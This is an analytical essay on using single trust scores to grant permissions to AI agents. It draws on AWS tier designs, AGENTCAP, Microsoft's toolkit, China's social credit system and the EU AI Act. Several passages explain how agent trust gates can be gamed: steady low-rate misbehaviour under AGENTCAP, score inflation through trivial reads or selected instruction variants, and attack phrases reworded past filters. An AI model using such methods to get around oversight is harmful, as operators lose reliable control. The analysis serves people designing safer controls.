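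An agent is fit for an action class if its risk is within the limit for that class. One score with one threshold per class can give every agent the right permissions if and only if the sets of agents fit for each class are nested, meaning that for any two classes, one set contains the other.

A single score with a threshold for each class of action can give every agent the right permissions only if the sets of agents fit for each class are nested. Any agent that reaches the higher of two thresholds also reaches the lower one, so if the permissions are right, every agent fit for the more demanding class is also fit for the other.

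Nesting is also sufficient for a single score to work. Suppose each agent gets one point for every class of action it is fit for, and the classes are ordered from the largest set of fit agents to the smallest. Because the sets are nested, an agent fit for one class is also fit for every earlier class, so an agent with k points is fit for exactly the first k classes. Setting the threshold for the kth class at k points then gives every agent the right permissions.

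Mathematicians call a nested arrangement like this a Ferrers relation. *On Covering Numbers, Young Diagrams, and the Local Dimension of Posets* (Damásdi, Felsner and colleagues, 2020) traces the term to Jacques Riguet, who showed that an arrangement is nested exactly when it passes a test on pairs. If one agent is fit for email and another for payments, at least one of them must be fit for both, and the same must hold for every pair of agents and every pair of classes. With 100 agents and 20 classes, a computer has to check about 940,000 combinations, which takes almost no time.

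A Ferrers relation is also called a Guttman scale. *Towards Ordinal Data Science* (2023) gives the example of students solving exercises of increasing difficulty. On a perfect Guttman scale, any student who solves a hard exercise also solves all the easier ones, so a student's total shows exactly which exercises they solved. A trust score depends on the same assumption when an agent at 700 may do everything that an agent at 400 may do, and more. The condition also orders the action classes from least to most demanding, as *A new approach on distributed systems* (2023) notes in more abstract terms.

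Real data usually fit a Guttman scale only approximately, so researchers either treat the exceptions as noise or look for more than one scale. With agents, many exceptions will be noise. If Y made 1,000 payments and 5 went wrong, its true error rate could still be as high as 1.05 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is just over the limit. It would take about 1,200 payments at the same error rate to show that Y was fit for the job. An operator with short records may therefore do better with a single ranking than with separate permissions based on a few lucky or unlucky actions. This is a good reason to start with one score, but it weakens as the records grow.

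If one score isn't enough, the operator can use several and set a threshold on each for every action class. The smallest number of scores that works is called the Ferrers dimension. For X and Y it is two. If each of 20 agents is unfit for a different one of 20 classes, the operator needs 20 scores. But if each agent is fit for only one class, a different one for each agent, two scores are enough. The operator can number the agents from 1 to 20 on one score and from 20 to 1 on the other. Agent 7 is then the only one with at least 7 on the first and at least 14 on the second. These scores would give the right permissions, but they would only label the agents, not measure their conduct, so the smallest number of scores isn't necessarily the most useful.

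Finding that smallest number can also be hard. *DimDraw* (2019) notes that the problem is NP-complete when the dimension is three or higher, so no known method is fast for every large table. But operators don't need the smallest number, and using several scores takes little computation. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026), an agent gets a capability only if its overall score passes one threshold and certain separate scores pass their own. The software can recalculate these permissions at every step because the work doesn't grow with the length of the agent's history.

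### Nested permissions in Multics

Computer designers chose nested permissions long before anyone scored agents, and they knew the choice involved a trade-off. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes the privilege rings of Multics, an early multi-user computer system. Ring 0 has the most access, and each ring after it has a subset of the previous ring's access. The rings that mosiddi describes for Microsoft's toolkit are nested in the same way.

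Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledge that rings can't support "mutually suspicious programs" within a single process. If two programs each need to keep data from the other, neither program's permissions can be a subset of the other's, as rings require. Agents X and Y have the same problem, because neither's permissions should include the other's.

They accepted this limit because arrangements without nesting were still a difficult research problem, whereas rings added little to the cost of the hardware. They also argued that people trust a protection system only if they are sure nobody can get around it, and that the best way to make them sure is to keep the system simple enough to understand completely. Simplicity is also one of the best arguments for a single score, because an auditor can check four tiers much more easily than separate permissions for 100 agents.

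Multics also kept a list, for each block of stored information, of the users who could access it, and the system checked that list before it considered rings. Two users could therefore work in the same ring without being able to read each other's files. An operator could likewise keep a simple set of tiers and add a list of the tools each agent may use. For X and Y, the list would mostly determine what each agent could do, and whoever wrote it would have to know each agent's record on email separately from its record on payments.

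### One number for each decision

To decide on one request from one agent, an operator needs only one number, the expected value of allowing it. The evidence may cover twenty dimensions, but once the operator has combined it into a probability of harm, p, they only need to check whether (1 − p) × B − p × L is positive, where B is the benefit if the action does no harm and L is the loss if it does. Combining many measurements into one number is therefore harmless in itself. Problems arise when an operator uses the same number for several decisions, such as those about an agent's emails and its payments.

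Research on omniprediction supports this reply. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for many loss functions, which are formulas for how bad each kind of mistake is. *Omnipredictors* (2021) introduced the idea for yes-or-no outcomes. For every loss function in a broad family, decisions based on the predictor do almost as well as the best rule in a chosen comparison set. The proof relies on multicalibration, which calibrates predictions within many groups at once. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) points out that the user can choose the loss function after training.

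A company that loses $90 from a bad email and one that loses $9,000 can use the same predicted risk and each set its own threshold. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell agent scores to many organisations, provided that each score predicts one outcome.

One probability is no longer enough when the size of the loss varies. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions*, give the example of a retailer that builds a model to forecast demand before it knows the wholesale price. Once it knows the price, it uses the forecast to decide how much to stock. The best amount depends on the price and on the whole range of possible demand, so an average isn't enough. For a large family of loss functions, they find that the number of summary figures needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ ε^(2/3), where ε is the permitted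 error. For an error of 1 per cent, that is about 20 figures, ignoring constant and slower-growing factors.

Suppose agent P loses $1,000 on one payment in 100, and agent Q loses $100,000 on one payment in 10,000. Both lose an average of $10 per payment. A company insured against anything above the first $1,000 of each loss should prefer Q, which would cost it only 10 cents per payment. A small company with no insurance and $50,000 in the bank should prefer P, because a single mistake by Q would bankrupt it. Even for payments alone, a score based on expected loss would rate P and Q equally, so neither company could use it to choose between them.

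### Scoring the request

If each decision needs its own score, the obvious approach is to score each requested action. *AgentTrust* (2026), which is unrelated to Red Hat's tool of the same name, argues that once agents can delete files and change cloud accounts, operators need to decide whether to trust each action rather than each agent. Its software checks every tool call and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or escalate to a person.

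Network security has used this approach for years. *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes networks that don't trust any user or device by default. Software decides on each request with a "trust algorithm", which NIST says can be criteria-based or score-based. A criteria-based algorithm grants access to a resource only if every condition set for that resource holds. A score-based algorithm adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold for that resource. If the total is too low, it may refuse the request or limit access, for example by letting the user read a file but not change it.

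A criteria-based algorithm can easily treat payments and email differently, because it can apply a condition about payment errors to payments and a different condition to email. A score-based algorithm can do so only if the score changes with the request. If it computes one confidence level per account and changes only the threshold, it has the same problem as a single trust score.

NIST also distinguishes singular algorithms, which evaluate each request on its own, from contextual ones, which take recent history into account. Suppose an employee in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. A singular algorithm may not flag this, because each request is within the employee's role, but a contextual one can raise an alert. NIST recommends contextual algorithms where the infrastructure allows them. An agent's record is therefore useful evidence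 even when the software scores requests, as one input among several.

More checks also bring more interruptions. NIST warns that repeatedly asking people to log in while they are behaving normally makes a system hard to use. It also expects an initial tuning period in which badly set thresholds block legitimate work. With agents, most interruptions would fall on the people who approve the agents' requests.

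Websites use Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* to detect bots. It gives each request a score from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0 (very likely a good interaction), and Google suggests a default threshold of 0.5. The website's developer names the action behind each request, such as logging in or buying something, and the service adapts its analysis to that action "because abusive behavior can vary". The same visitor can therefore have different scores for different actions, all on the same simple scale.

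Google also recommends different responses to a low score for different actions. At login, a site might ask for a second proof of identity. A social network might send a risky comment to a moderator. The site also has to check that the action name in the reply is the one it expected. Otherwise, an attacker could use a good result from the home page to log in.

Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* describes a separate score for text-message fraud, in which attackers make money by getting a site to send texts. This score runs in the opposite direction from the usual one, so 1.0 means high confidence that fraud is occurring. A developer who applied the usual threshold to it would let the fraud through and block honest users.

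The usual score has 11 levels, but a site without a billing account sees only four of them (0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9), so thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 all have the same effect. Google recommends running the service without blocking anyone at first and choosing thresholds after looking at real traffic. The service also has a warning code for sites with too little traffic for a reliable analysis. Agent operators would have the same difficulty with rare actions, because a company whose agents make three large payments a month has too few cases to tell whether its threshold is sensible.

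The score can also depend on the field of work. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes software that gives more weight to valid citations in health care and to correct calculations in finance. The software signals whether the agent should proceed and also reports the separate scores, so an operator can see why a request failed, for example because it cited a source that doesn't exist.

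### Tiers, and scores that move back and forth

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing company AWS, combines a single score with checks on each request. AWS scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25 per cent of the score, efficiency for 15 per cent, and safety, consistency and compliance for 20 per cent each. The score puts the agent in one of four tiers.

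| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

If only the average counted, an agent that scored 0 on safety and 100 on everything else would get 80 and reach T3. AWS prevents this by setting a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down at once. If human reviewers reject 30 per cent of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score can't exceed 70.

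AWS uses hysteresis, setting a higher threshold for moving up than for moving down. With a single threshold, an agent whose score stayed near it might gain and lose a tool several times in an hour. An agent must reach 76 to enter T3 but leaves it only when its score falls to 71, the bottom of the range. To be promoted, it must also keep its score high enough for a window of 50 actions.

The 5-point gap is about as large as the variation in scores due to chance. For an agent that passes each check 71 per cent of the time, the 50-action average has a standard deviation of about 3 points if failures on the five dimensions are unrelated, and about 6 if they always happen together. The gap will therefore prevent some of the back-and-forth, and the requirement to stay above the line for 50 actions probably prevents much of the rest.

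A stable tier can still rest on the wrong evidence. An agent in T1 can only read and list, so it is given permission to write on the basis of a live record that includes no writes. AWS limits the danger by requiring human approval for high-risk actions in T2 and by testing each version before release, including with attacks. But each promotion depends on only about 100 recent actions, and an agent that fails 3 per cent of the time could still produce a perfect record of that length. The payment in the earlier example needed a risk below 0.1 per cent, which would take about 3,000 payments without a failure to show.

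*AGENTCAP* (2026) controls agents with a single score between 0 and 1 and makes trust much easier to lose than to regain. After a normal action, the score t becomes t + 0.01 × (1 − t). After an anomaly, such as an action that the gate refuses, it becomes 0.7 × t. An agent starts at 0.8, and three anomalies in a row lower its score to 0.560, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox after the third.

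These rules stop an agent that suddenly starts to misbehave, but they allow one to misbehave at a steady rate. After one anomaly, 79 normal actions bring the agent's score back above 0.8, so it could have one anomaly in every 80 actions indefinitely without losing permission to write. That rate, 1.25 per cent, might be acceptable for the $10 email but is more than twelve times too high for the payment. The number of anomalies that sends an agent to the sandbox also depends heavily on the settings, ranging from 1 to 10 in tests of 23 versions of the rules.

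AWS's design supplements the trust score with checks before each tool call. Software inside the agent's own process looks for known attack phrases, passwords in the request, destructive tools and departures from the agent's usual behaviour. One match with a known attack phrase blocks the call, whatever the agent's tier. AWS calls these checks "fast first-pass filters, not a complete defense", because an attacker can reword a phrase.

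A second set of rules runs outside the agent, where the agent can't interfere with it. These rules block any action that no policy permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides all rules that allow it. They also take into account the details of each request. AWS's tiers are nested, so they can't give both X and Y the right permissions. But an operator could put both agents in T3 and add one rule that forbids X from making payments and another that forbids Y from sending email.

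## Social credit: carrying a penalty from one area of life to another

When an AI agent has a single trust score, handling an email badly can lower the score enough to block a payment, whereas a rule against sending email would restrict only its email. People face something similar when misconduct in one area of life is also penalized in others. The best-known example is China's social credit system, which foreign reports have often described as a single number that the state gives every citizen.

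China has no single social credit score. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by a research institute in Berlin, found that the plan never included one, and Pekingnology's *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse* agrees. Pekingnology's author works for China's state news agency, but MERICS has no reason to favor the Chinese government, which sanctioned it in 2021. The system is a collection of blacklists, company ratings and local point schemes. MERICS counts 47 institutions that shape it, often with different rules.

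### Blacklists and joint punishment

China's social credit system grew out of attempts in the 1990s to help banks judge borrowers with no financial history. In 2014 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a planning outline for the years to 2020 that made the system a tool for enforcing laws of all kinds. Agencies were to keep and share files on people, companies, social organisations and government bodies.

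Many agencies publish blacklists of serious offenders in their own field, such as food safety. The courts keep the most important list, which names people and companies that refuse to pay what a court has ordered even though they can. Pekingnology explains that many people who lost civil lawsuits used to ignore the judgment. In the 28 model cities that MERICS studied, defaulters on court orders made up 70 to 90 per cent of blacklistings. These cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, about 0.5 per cent of their combined population.

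Joint punishment carries the penalty into other areas. Agencies agree to restrict anyone on each other's lists, following the leadership's principle "Once proven untrustworthy, restrictions should apply everywhere". A debtor on the court list can't buy plane tickets or stay in luxury hotels. These bans have some connection with the debt, since the money saved could go to the creditor. Some public schools have also turned away children because a parent was on the list, which is harder to connect with the debt.

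The penalty may also be out of proportion to the offence. MERICS found companies that had failed to pay small fines, in one case 600 yuan (about $85), on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of billions.

A blacklist has one advantage over a score. A debtor can find out which judgment put him on the list and what he must pay to get off it, while the owner of an agent with a score of 640 may not know what lowered the score or what would raise it.

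### General and sector grades for companies

*China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Trivium China, 2020) reports that the system keeps a file on every legal entity, using data from at least 44 state agencies. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*, dated 29 March 2026, sets out a national method for turning such files into grades.

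Under the plan, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, gives each company a general grade from A to D for how well it obeys the law. Each sector's regulator then gives the company its own grade, and must count the general grade toward it. The regulator decides how much weight the general grade gets, but a company with a general D can't get an A in any sector.

This is a much milder cap than the one in AgentAudit. A company with a general D could still get a B for food safety if its kitchens are clean and the regulator gives the general grade little weight. If the regulator gives it heavy weight, problems in other areas could pull the sector grade down much further. A general trust score for agents could feed into separate scores for email and payments in the same way.

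The plan also separates government grades, which measure whether a company obeys the law, from commercial ratings, which measure whether it is likely to default. A single score would mix the two. However, the plan encourages rating agencies to use the government grades too, and eventually aims for a unified system. Under the plan, regulators must remove, by the end of 2026, local company ratings that don't follow the national rules.

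### Rongcheng's points

Some Chinese cities have given residents scores, most famously Rongcheng, in the eastern province of Shandong. According to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, each adult begins with 1,000 points, and more than 200 kinds of conduct can raise or lower that number. The total determines a grade from AAA to D. The table shows examples from the newspaper's visit to a village in Rongcheng and from econlife (2018), an economics blog.

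| Conduct | Effect |
|---|---|
| Heroic act | +30 |
| Giving the village a television worth 3,000 yuan | +30 |
| Having a son in the army in Tibet | +10 |
| Spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop | +2 |
| Traffic ticket | −5 |
| Drunk driving | Grade C, whatever the total |

If village points count in full towards the city score, the television makes up for six traffic tickets, at 500 yuan each, but the eight hours of work don't make up for even one. Drunk driving is the exception, because good deeds can't prevent the drop to C.

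Residents with high grades could get cheaper heating, bicycle hire without a deposit and better terms on loans. But most people had an A, and few of the people the newspaper met in the city centre had heard of the scheme, although the government had spent seven years setting it up and promoting it. The scheme also used less technology than its reputation suggests. In the village, a woman recorded good deeds with pen and paper and added up the points on an old calculator. MIT Technology Review's *China's social credit system isn't as Orwellian as it sounds* notes that no AI was involved.

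Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarises work by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas (2024) on a city of a million people that they call Meritown. The city's 2019 regulation has 389 rules, of which 124 reward conduct and 265 punish it. A person who abuses a family member loses 50 points and can earn them back with 300 hours of volunteering. During the pandemic, the city added a 100-point reward for helping with disease control, which is enough to offset two such penalties.

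Meritown also has 71 severe offences that immediately lower a resident's grade. A quarter of them are political, and two-thirds of those involve petitioning the local government, which is legal. The list reflects what officials want to discourage, which isn't always what harms other residents. The modules that trigger AgentAudit's cap likewise reflect what its designers consider critical.

Later limits made many of these schemes milder. According to MERICS, pilot schemes that scored conduct beyond what the law requires have either closed or become voluntary, and low scorers lose only minor rewards. Weihai, the larger city that administers Rongcheng, left jaywalking, running red lights and parking fees out of its scoring. Meritown's written rules don't match MERICS's account, since they give every adult a score and put people with a D under police monitoring. Meritown may have relaxed the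 rules in practice, or MERICS's summary may be too general.

Xiamen's score is an example of the milder kind of scheme. Fujian Daily's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026) reports that 999,000 residents have signed up to use it to get treatment at public hospitals without paying in advance. The city says this has saved them more than 14 million minutes of waiting, or about 14 minutes each.

### Sesame Credit

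People often confuse the state system with Sesame Credit, a commercial score from Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba. Ant launched it in 2015 for users of its Alipay app. Scores run from 350 to 950, and users with high scores can rent things without a deposit, for example. Sesame Credit is closer to a loyalty programme combined with a credit score than to a blacklist.

Sesame Credit and the official system have overlapped, however. Wikipedia's *Social Credit System* says that Sesame Credit began deducting points from people who defaulted on court fines, so someone who defaulted could lose the ability to rent without a deposit. MERICS reports that the government considered involving technology companies in the official system but then excluded them, partly because it feared a backlash.

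### Limits on punishment since 2020

The central government has spent several years restraining local officials. In November 2020 the State Council decided that agencies may record conduct as untrustworthy only if a law or regulation provides for it, and that penalties must be proportionate. It also said that officials may not force banks or news media to punish people on the lists, and that people who correct their misconduct must have a way to get off the lists.

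A draft law followed in November 2022, the first legislation to define the system's scope and structure, according to China Briefing's *Building China's Social Credit System*. 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?* argued that the draft put unifying the rules ahead of clarifying them. The law was still not in force in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*, and China's State Council (2026) didn't mention it in its May summary of the year's legislative priorities.

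In the meantime, guidelines govern the system. The Communist Party and the State Council issued the latest general set, *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (2025), in March 2025. Under these guidelines, local governments may score individuals but may use the scores only as a reference for giving rewards, and the scores must not include private information or information unrelated to credit. The guidelines also warn against overusing credit measures.

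But the same guidelines expand the blacklists, calling for new lists of serious offenders in property, the internet, recruitment and long-term energy contracts. Agencies can bar listed people and companies from government funding, tax breaks, issuing shares or civil service jobs, depending on who is listed. Penalties therefore still carry over from one area of life to another, though through lists of named offences more than through scores. Each penalty that reduces someone's rights needs a legal basis, but a local regulation is enough. Fujian province's regulation took effect in September 2026 and requires penalties for people on the court list to be proportionate.

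Getting off a list doesn't erase the record of past conduct. Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (October 2026) explains that credit repair changes a record from "unrepaired" to "repaired" and leaves the history in place. In Microsoft's running average, by contrast, good events gradually cancel a bad one in the total, even if no one has checked whether the agent's owner fixed the cause.

### What Chinese people think of it

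Genia Kostka's *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019) describes an online survey of 2,209 people in China in early 2018. About 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, and 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was higher among older, richer, better-educated and urban respondents.

The survey reached only internet users, and some of them may have been reluctant to criticise a government policy. It covered both commercial and official schemes, and while about 80 per cent of respondents used a commercial scheme, only 7 per cent said they took part in one run by local government. Many of those who approved may therefore have been thinking of benefits such as deposit-free bicycle hire rather than penalties such as travel bans.

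Support for the social credit system seems to depend on what people know about it. In an experiment with 750 students, published in 2022, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao found that telling students the state could use the system for repression lowered support, while telling others that it helps to maintain social order didn't raise it. MERICS cites a survey by a Chinese newspaper's research centre in which 83.9 per cent of respondents were afraid of being blacklisted without knowing it. People can approve of punishing debtors who are able to pay but don't, and still worry about mistakes.

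### Separate spheres and contextual integrity

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known argument against letting a person's standing in one area of life decide what they get in another. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that different goods should be distributed for different reasons. Medical care should go to people who are ill, and public office to people who are qualified. Injustice arises when one good becomes "dominant", so that whoever has it can get all the others, as when money buys votes.

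Walzer mostly discussed advantages, but his argument also applies to disadvantages. An unpaid debt is a good reason to seize a debtor's assets, but not to refuse the debtor's child a school place, because the debt has nothing to do with why children should go to school. A single score that decides access to everything is an especially strong form of dominance, because someone who loses a good score loses access to everything at once.

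Walzer thought that the meaning of each good, and so the boundary between spheres, depends on the beliefs a society's members share. His argument is therefore weaker in a society where most people believe that honesty about debts should affect access to schools and jobs. Kostka's survey could be evidence of such a belief, though people can approve of a system they understand only vaguely without agreeing that a particular penalty is fair.

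Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information, built partly on Walzer in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which concerns information that moves from one area of life to another. She argues that each context has norms about who may share what information about whom, with whom and on what terms. A patient can expect a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. Sharing them with the employer breaks the norms even if the results are accurate and the employer never acts on them.

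In her later work, Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the context better than the old norms did. Knowing about an unpaid court judgment can help a lender lend more responsibly, which is part of what lending is for, but it doesn't help a school teach.

An AI agent has no claim to a fair share of anything, and nobody wrongs it by combining its records. These arguments therefore protect agents only indirectly, through the people whose information is in those records. An agent's log may include its owner's instructions and other people's emails, and an issuer that collects logs from many companies takes this information out of the context in which people shared it. Otherwise, whether an agent's email record should count in payments depends on how well it predicts the agent's conduct there.

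### Prediction and punishment

Defenders of carrying penalties from one area of life to another argue that misconduct in one area is evidence about conduct in another. They also argue that wider consequences deter misconduct.

Suppose 2 per cent of restaurants falsify their hygiene records, and unpaid court judgments are twice as common among them as among the rest. An unpaid judgment then raises the probability that a restaurant's records are falsified from 2 per cent to 3.9 per cent. That could justify inspecting the restaurant earlier but not closing it, because about 96 of every 100 restaurants closed on this ground would have honest records.

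The factor of two has to come from data, and it can be very different for another pair of behaviours. Credit records help predict insurance claims, but there is much less evidence that they predict conduct at work. Correlations between AI behaviours also differ widely from one pair to the next.

Deterrence doesn't require a connection between the two areas. Suppose a man refuses to pay a debt of 10,000 yuan, and the court has a 20 per cent chance of finding his money. Refusing then saves him 8,000 yuan on average. If a travel ban is certain and would cost him more than that, he does better to pay. This is a serious argument where courts struggle to enforce their judgments, and enforcing them was the court list's original purpose.

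It also shows why penalties need limits. A penalty worth slightly more than 480 yuan would be enough for a debt of 600 yuan, so a ban that costs a person thousands is excessive, though the same ban may be too weak for a debt of a million. A person who already faces every restriction has nothing more to lose by committing another offence. MERICS says deterrence is one of the system's main purposes, but this isn't evidence that the system deters people.

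When a penalty should end also depends on which of the two justifications it rests on. A travel ban meant to make a debtor pay should end once he has paid. A penalty based on a prediction should change only as much as the risk does, and someone who paid under threat may still be a riskier borrower than someone who always paid on time.

Trust scores for agents often mix punishment with prediction. For example, when an agent breaks a rule, Microsoft's toolkit also takes points from a neighbouring agent that did nothing wrong. This is no better than excluding a debtor's child from school if it is meant as a punishment, but it could make sense as a prediction, since an attack on one agent may have spread to the agents it works with. In that case, the software should return the points as soon as a check shows that the neighbour is unaffected.

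### The EU ban on social scoring

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of scores outright. Article 5(1)(c) applies to AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Nobody may sell or use such a system if the resulting score leads to either of these:

- unfavourable treatment in social contexts unrelated to those the data came from
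- unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour

The European Commission published guidelines in February 2025 on how it interprets the prohibitions on certain AI practices (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU Court of Justice makes the final decision on interpretation.

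The Commission illustrates the test about unrelated contexts with a tax authority that selects returns for inspection partly on the basis of taxpayers' social habits and internet connections, which are not relevant in the way income and property would be. It notes that such uses mostly go against people's reasonable expectations, which is close to Nissenbaum's argument. It illustrates the test about proportion with a town that withdraws benefits from residents with low trustworthiness scores, partly because they returned library books late or put out rubbish on the wrong day.

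The ban applies to companies as well as governments, and extra inspections can count as unfavourable treatment even if they cause no particular harm. Rewards can fall under it too, because people who don't get them are treated less favourably. It can also apply when, as in the SCHUFA case, one organisation produces the score and another uses it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the amount of human intervention could affect whether a score falls under this ban or under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

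But the ban covers only AI systems, so it would not apply to the village in Rongcheng, which uses pen, paper and a calculator, although other European laws could still apply. Scores for a specific and lawful purpose, such as ordinary credit scores, remain legal if the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate.

### When an agent's score affects its owner

The ban in Article 5(1)(c) protects people and groups of people. It does not protect AI agents, so a company may refuse an agent a payment because of a bad email without breaking the ban. In principle, the ban doesn't protect companies that own agents either.

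The legal answer could change if the score also evaluates a person. Suppose a freelance translator tells her agent to send so many unwanted messages that its score falls, and a bank then uses that score to refuse her a mortgage. The bank may be breaking the law, because the score partly measures her own behaviour and is being used against her in an unrelated context. If an online marketplace only stopped the agent from sending messages there, the penalty would be closely related to the conduct and probably lawful.

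Whether the ban applies also depends on how the score is calculated, because the AI Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A simple weighted average of logged violations may therefore fall outside the ban, while a score from a language model acting as judge probably falls within it, even if the translator loses her mortgage in both cases.

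The Commission says that the ban on social scoring may also cover a score for an organisation if the score combines evaluations of individual people's behaviour and directly affects those people. The ban could therefore apply to a company that scored each employee's agent on the instructions the employee gave it, then used the combined score to cut the whole team's pay. It would probably not apply if the score fell only because the supplier had released a worse model, since the score would then be an evaluation of the product.

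## How agents and their owners respond once a score grants permissions

An owner whose agent has a score of 690 and needs 700 to make payments has a reason to raise the score. The owner may make the agent more careful, as the operator hoped, or may look for an easier way to gain the points. If enough owners choose the easier way, a score of 700 will no longer indicate the same level of care as it did before permissions depended on it.

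### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart pointed out that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's more general wording from 1997 is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Website owners responded this way to Google's search rankings. Google ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them, because a link usually meant that somebody found the page useful. Once a high rank brought in customers, people filled guest books and discussion boards with links to their own sites. In 2005 Google said it would ignore links with a special tag, and most forums then added the tag to every link their users posted, including honest recommendations.

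The same thing can happen to agents even if none of them gets worse. Suppose 800 careful agents get 1 per cent of payments wrong and 200 careless ones get 10 per cent wrong. Before the score controls anything, 700 of the careful agents and 20 of the careless ones score above 700, and together they would get 1.25 per cent of payments wrong. Then a gate allows payments at a score of 700, and the owners of 90 more careless agents raise their agents' scores past it by giving them easy tasks. The group's error rate rises to 2.2 per cent, but an operator who calibrated the score on the old records will still expect 1.25 per cent.

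Owners can cause this effect without meaning to. Suppose an owner tries 20 versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score. If all 20 deserve 85 out of 100 and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 91 on average. A version with that score would pass a threshold of 90 even though it is no better than the other 19.

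### Holmström and Milgrom's model

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If working more on one task makes it harder to work on the others, rewarding the measured tasks leads the worker to put less effort into the rest. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

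An agent's owner can face the same choice. Suppose she has 10 hours a week to improve her agent. She can spend m hours on finishing more tasks, which raises the score, and u hours on resistance to hidden instructions, which rarely shows in the log because attacks are rare. Without a gate, the work is worth this much to her:

$100 × √m + $100 × √u

She does best by spending 5 hours on each. If the permissions that come with a higher score double her return on finished tasks, the first term becomes $200 × √m, and she now does best when m is 8 hours and u is 2. Her agent's score goes up, but the value of the work under the original formula falls from $447 to $424. The total loss is larger if a successful attack harms other people.

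She might also work more hours because of the gate, but she would need to work 25 hours a week before her time on hidden instructions returned to 5. Holmström and Milgrom's remedies are to weaken the reward, sometimes to a fixed wage, or to put the tasks that are easy to measure into a separate job. An operator could also start measuring the neglected task, for example with simulated attacks. The incentive would then work in the operator's favour. This is a strong argument for letting scores control permissions, since some owners would otherwise have little commercial reason to fix a weakness that mostly harms others.

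### Trust earned on small transactions

A single score also lets the trust an agent earns on low-stakes actions count towards high-stakes ones. Online marketplaces have the same problem. *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision* (Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd, 2007) describes how reputation systems let buyers and sellers rate each other and combine the ratings to help strangers decide whom to deal with. If a rating for a $2 postcard counts as much as one for a $2,000 camera, a seller can build a reputation on postcards and then take the money for a camera without sending it. In 2009, Audun Jøsang and Jennifer Golbeck called this the exploitation of a value imbalance.

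Some evidence of such behaviour comes from eBay. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan described in 2006 how people sold almost worthless items there so that both sides could collect positive ratings. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that sellers received negative ratings more often just before they left the site than over their whole careers. Some may have been exploiting a good reputation before leaving, but failing businesses that sent parcels late would show the same pattern. Neither study measured how often sellers moved from honest sales of cheap items to dishonest sales of expensive ones.

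Microsoft's toolkit shows how quickly an agent could build up a score on small tasks. In the first example in its tutorial, a successful file read counts as a completed task. The table applies the toolkit's running average, which gives each new signal a default weight of 0.1, to a new agent that starts at 50 on every dimension and makes no mistakes.

| Dimensions that get a top signal from each event | Events needed to reach 700 | Events needed to reach 900 | Highest possible score |
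|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance and output quality (a completed task) | 21 | Never | 725 |
| These two and security posture (a completed task also logged as authorised access) | 9 | Never | 850 |
| All five | 5 | 16 | 1000 |

The agent therefore can't reach 900 just by completing tasks, but 21 file reads are enough to reach 700. The tutorial's sample rule requires a score of 700 to write to a database, and Microsoft's default requires the same score for unrestricted communication with other agents. Another part of the toolkit adds a fixed 5 points for each positive signal, so 40 signals take an agent from 500 to 700.

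### Weighting events by their stakes

An obvious fix is to make small events count for less. Each of Microsoft's signals has an importance weight, which is 1 unless the operator changes it. Suppose an operator gives file reads a weight of 0.01 and multiplies the 0.1 in the running average by that weight. Even with top signals on all five dimensions, an agent would then need 1,609 reads, rather than 16, to reach a score of 900.

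An agent then has to do 100 times as much trivial work to earn the same score, but software can read 1,609 files in an afternoon. To prevent this, the operator has to cap the total that reads can add to the score, or ignore reads when deciding about payments. An agent that has only read files then has no record that counts toward payments, so the operator has to start it on small, supervised or simulated payments.

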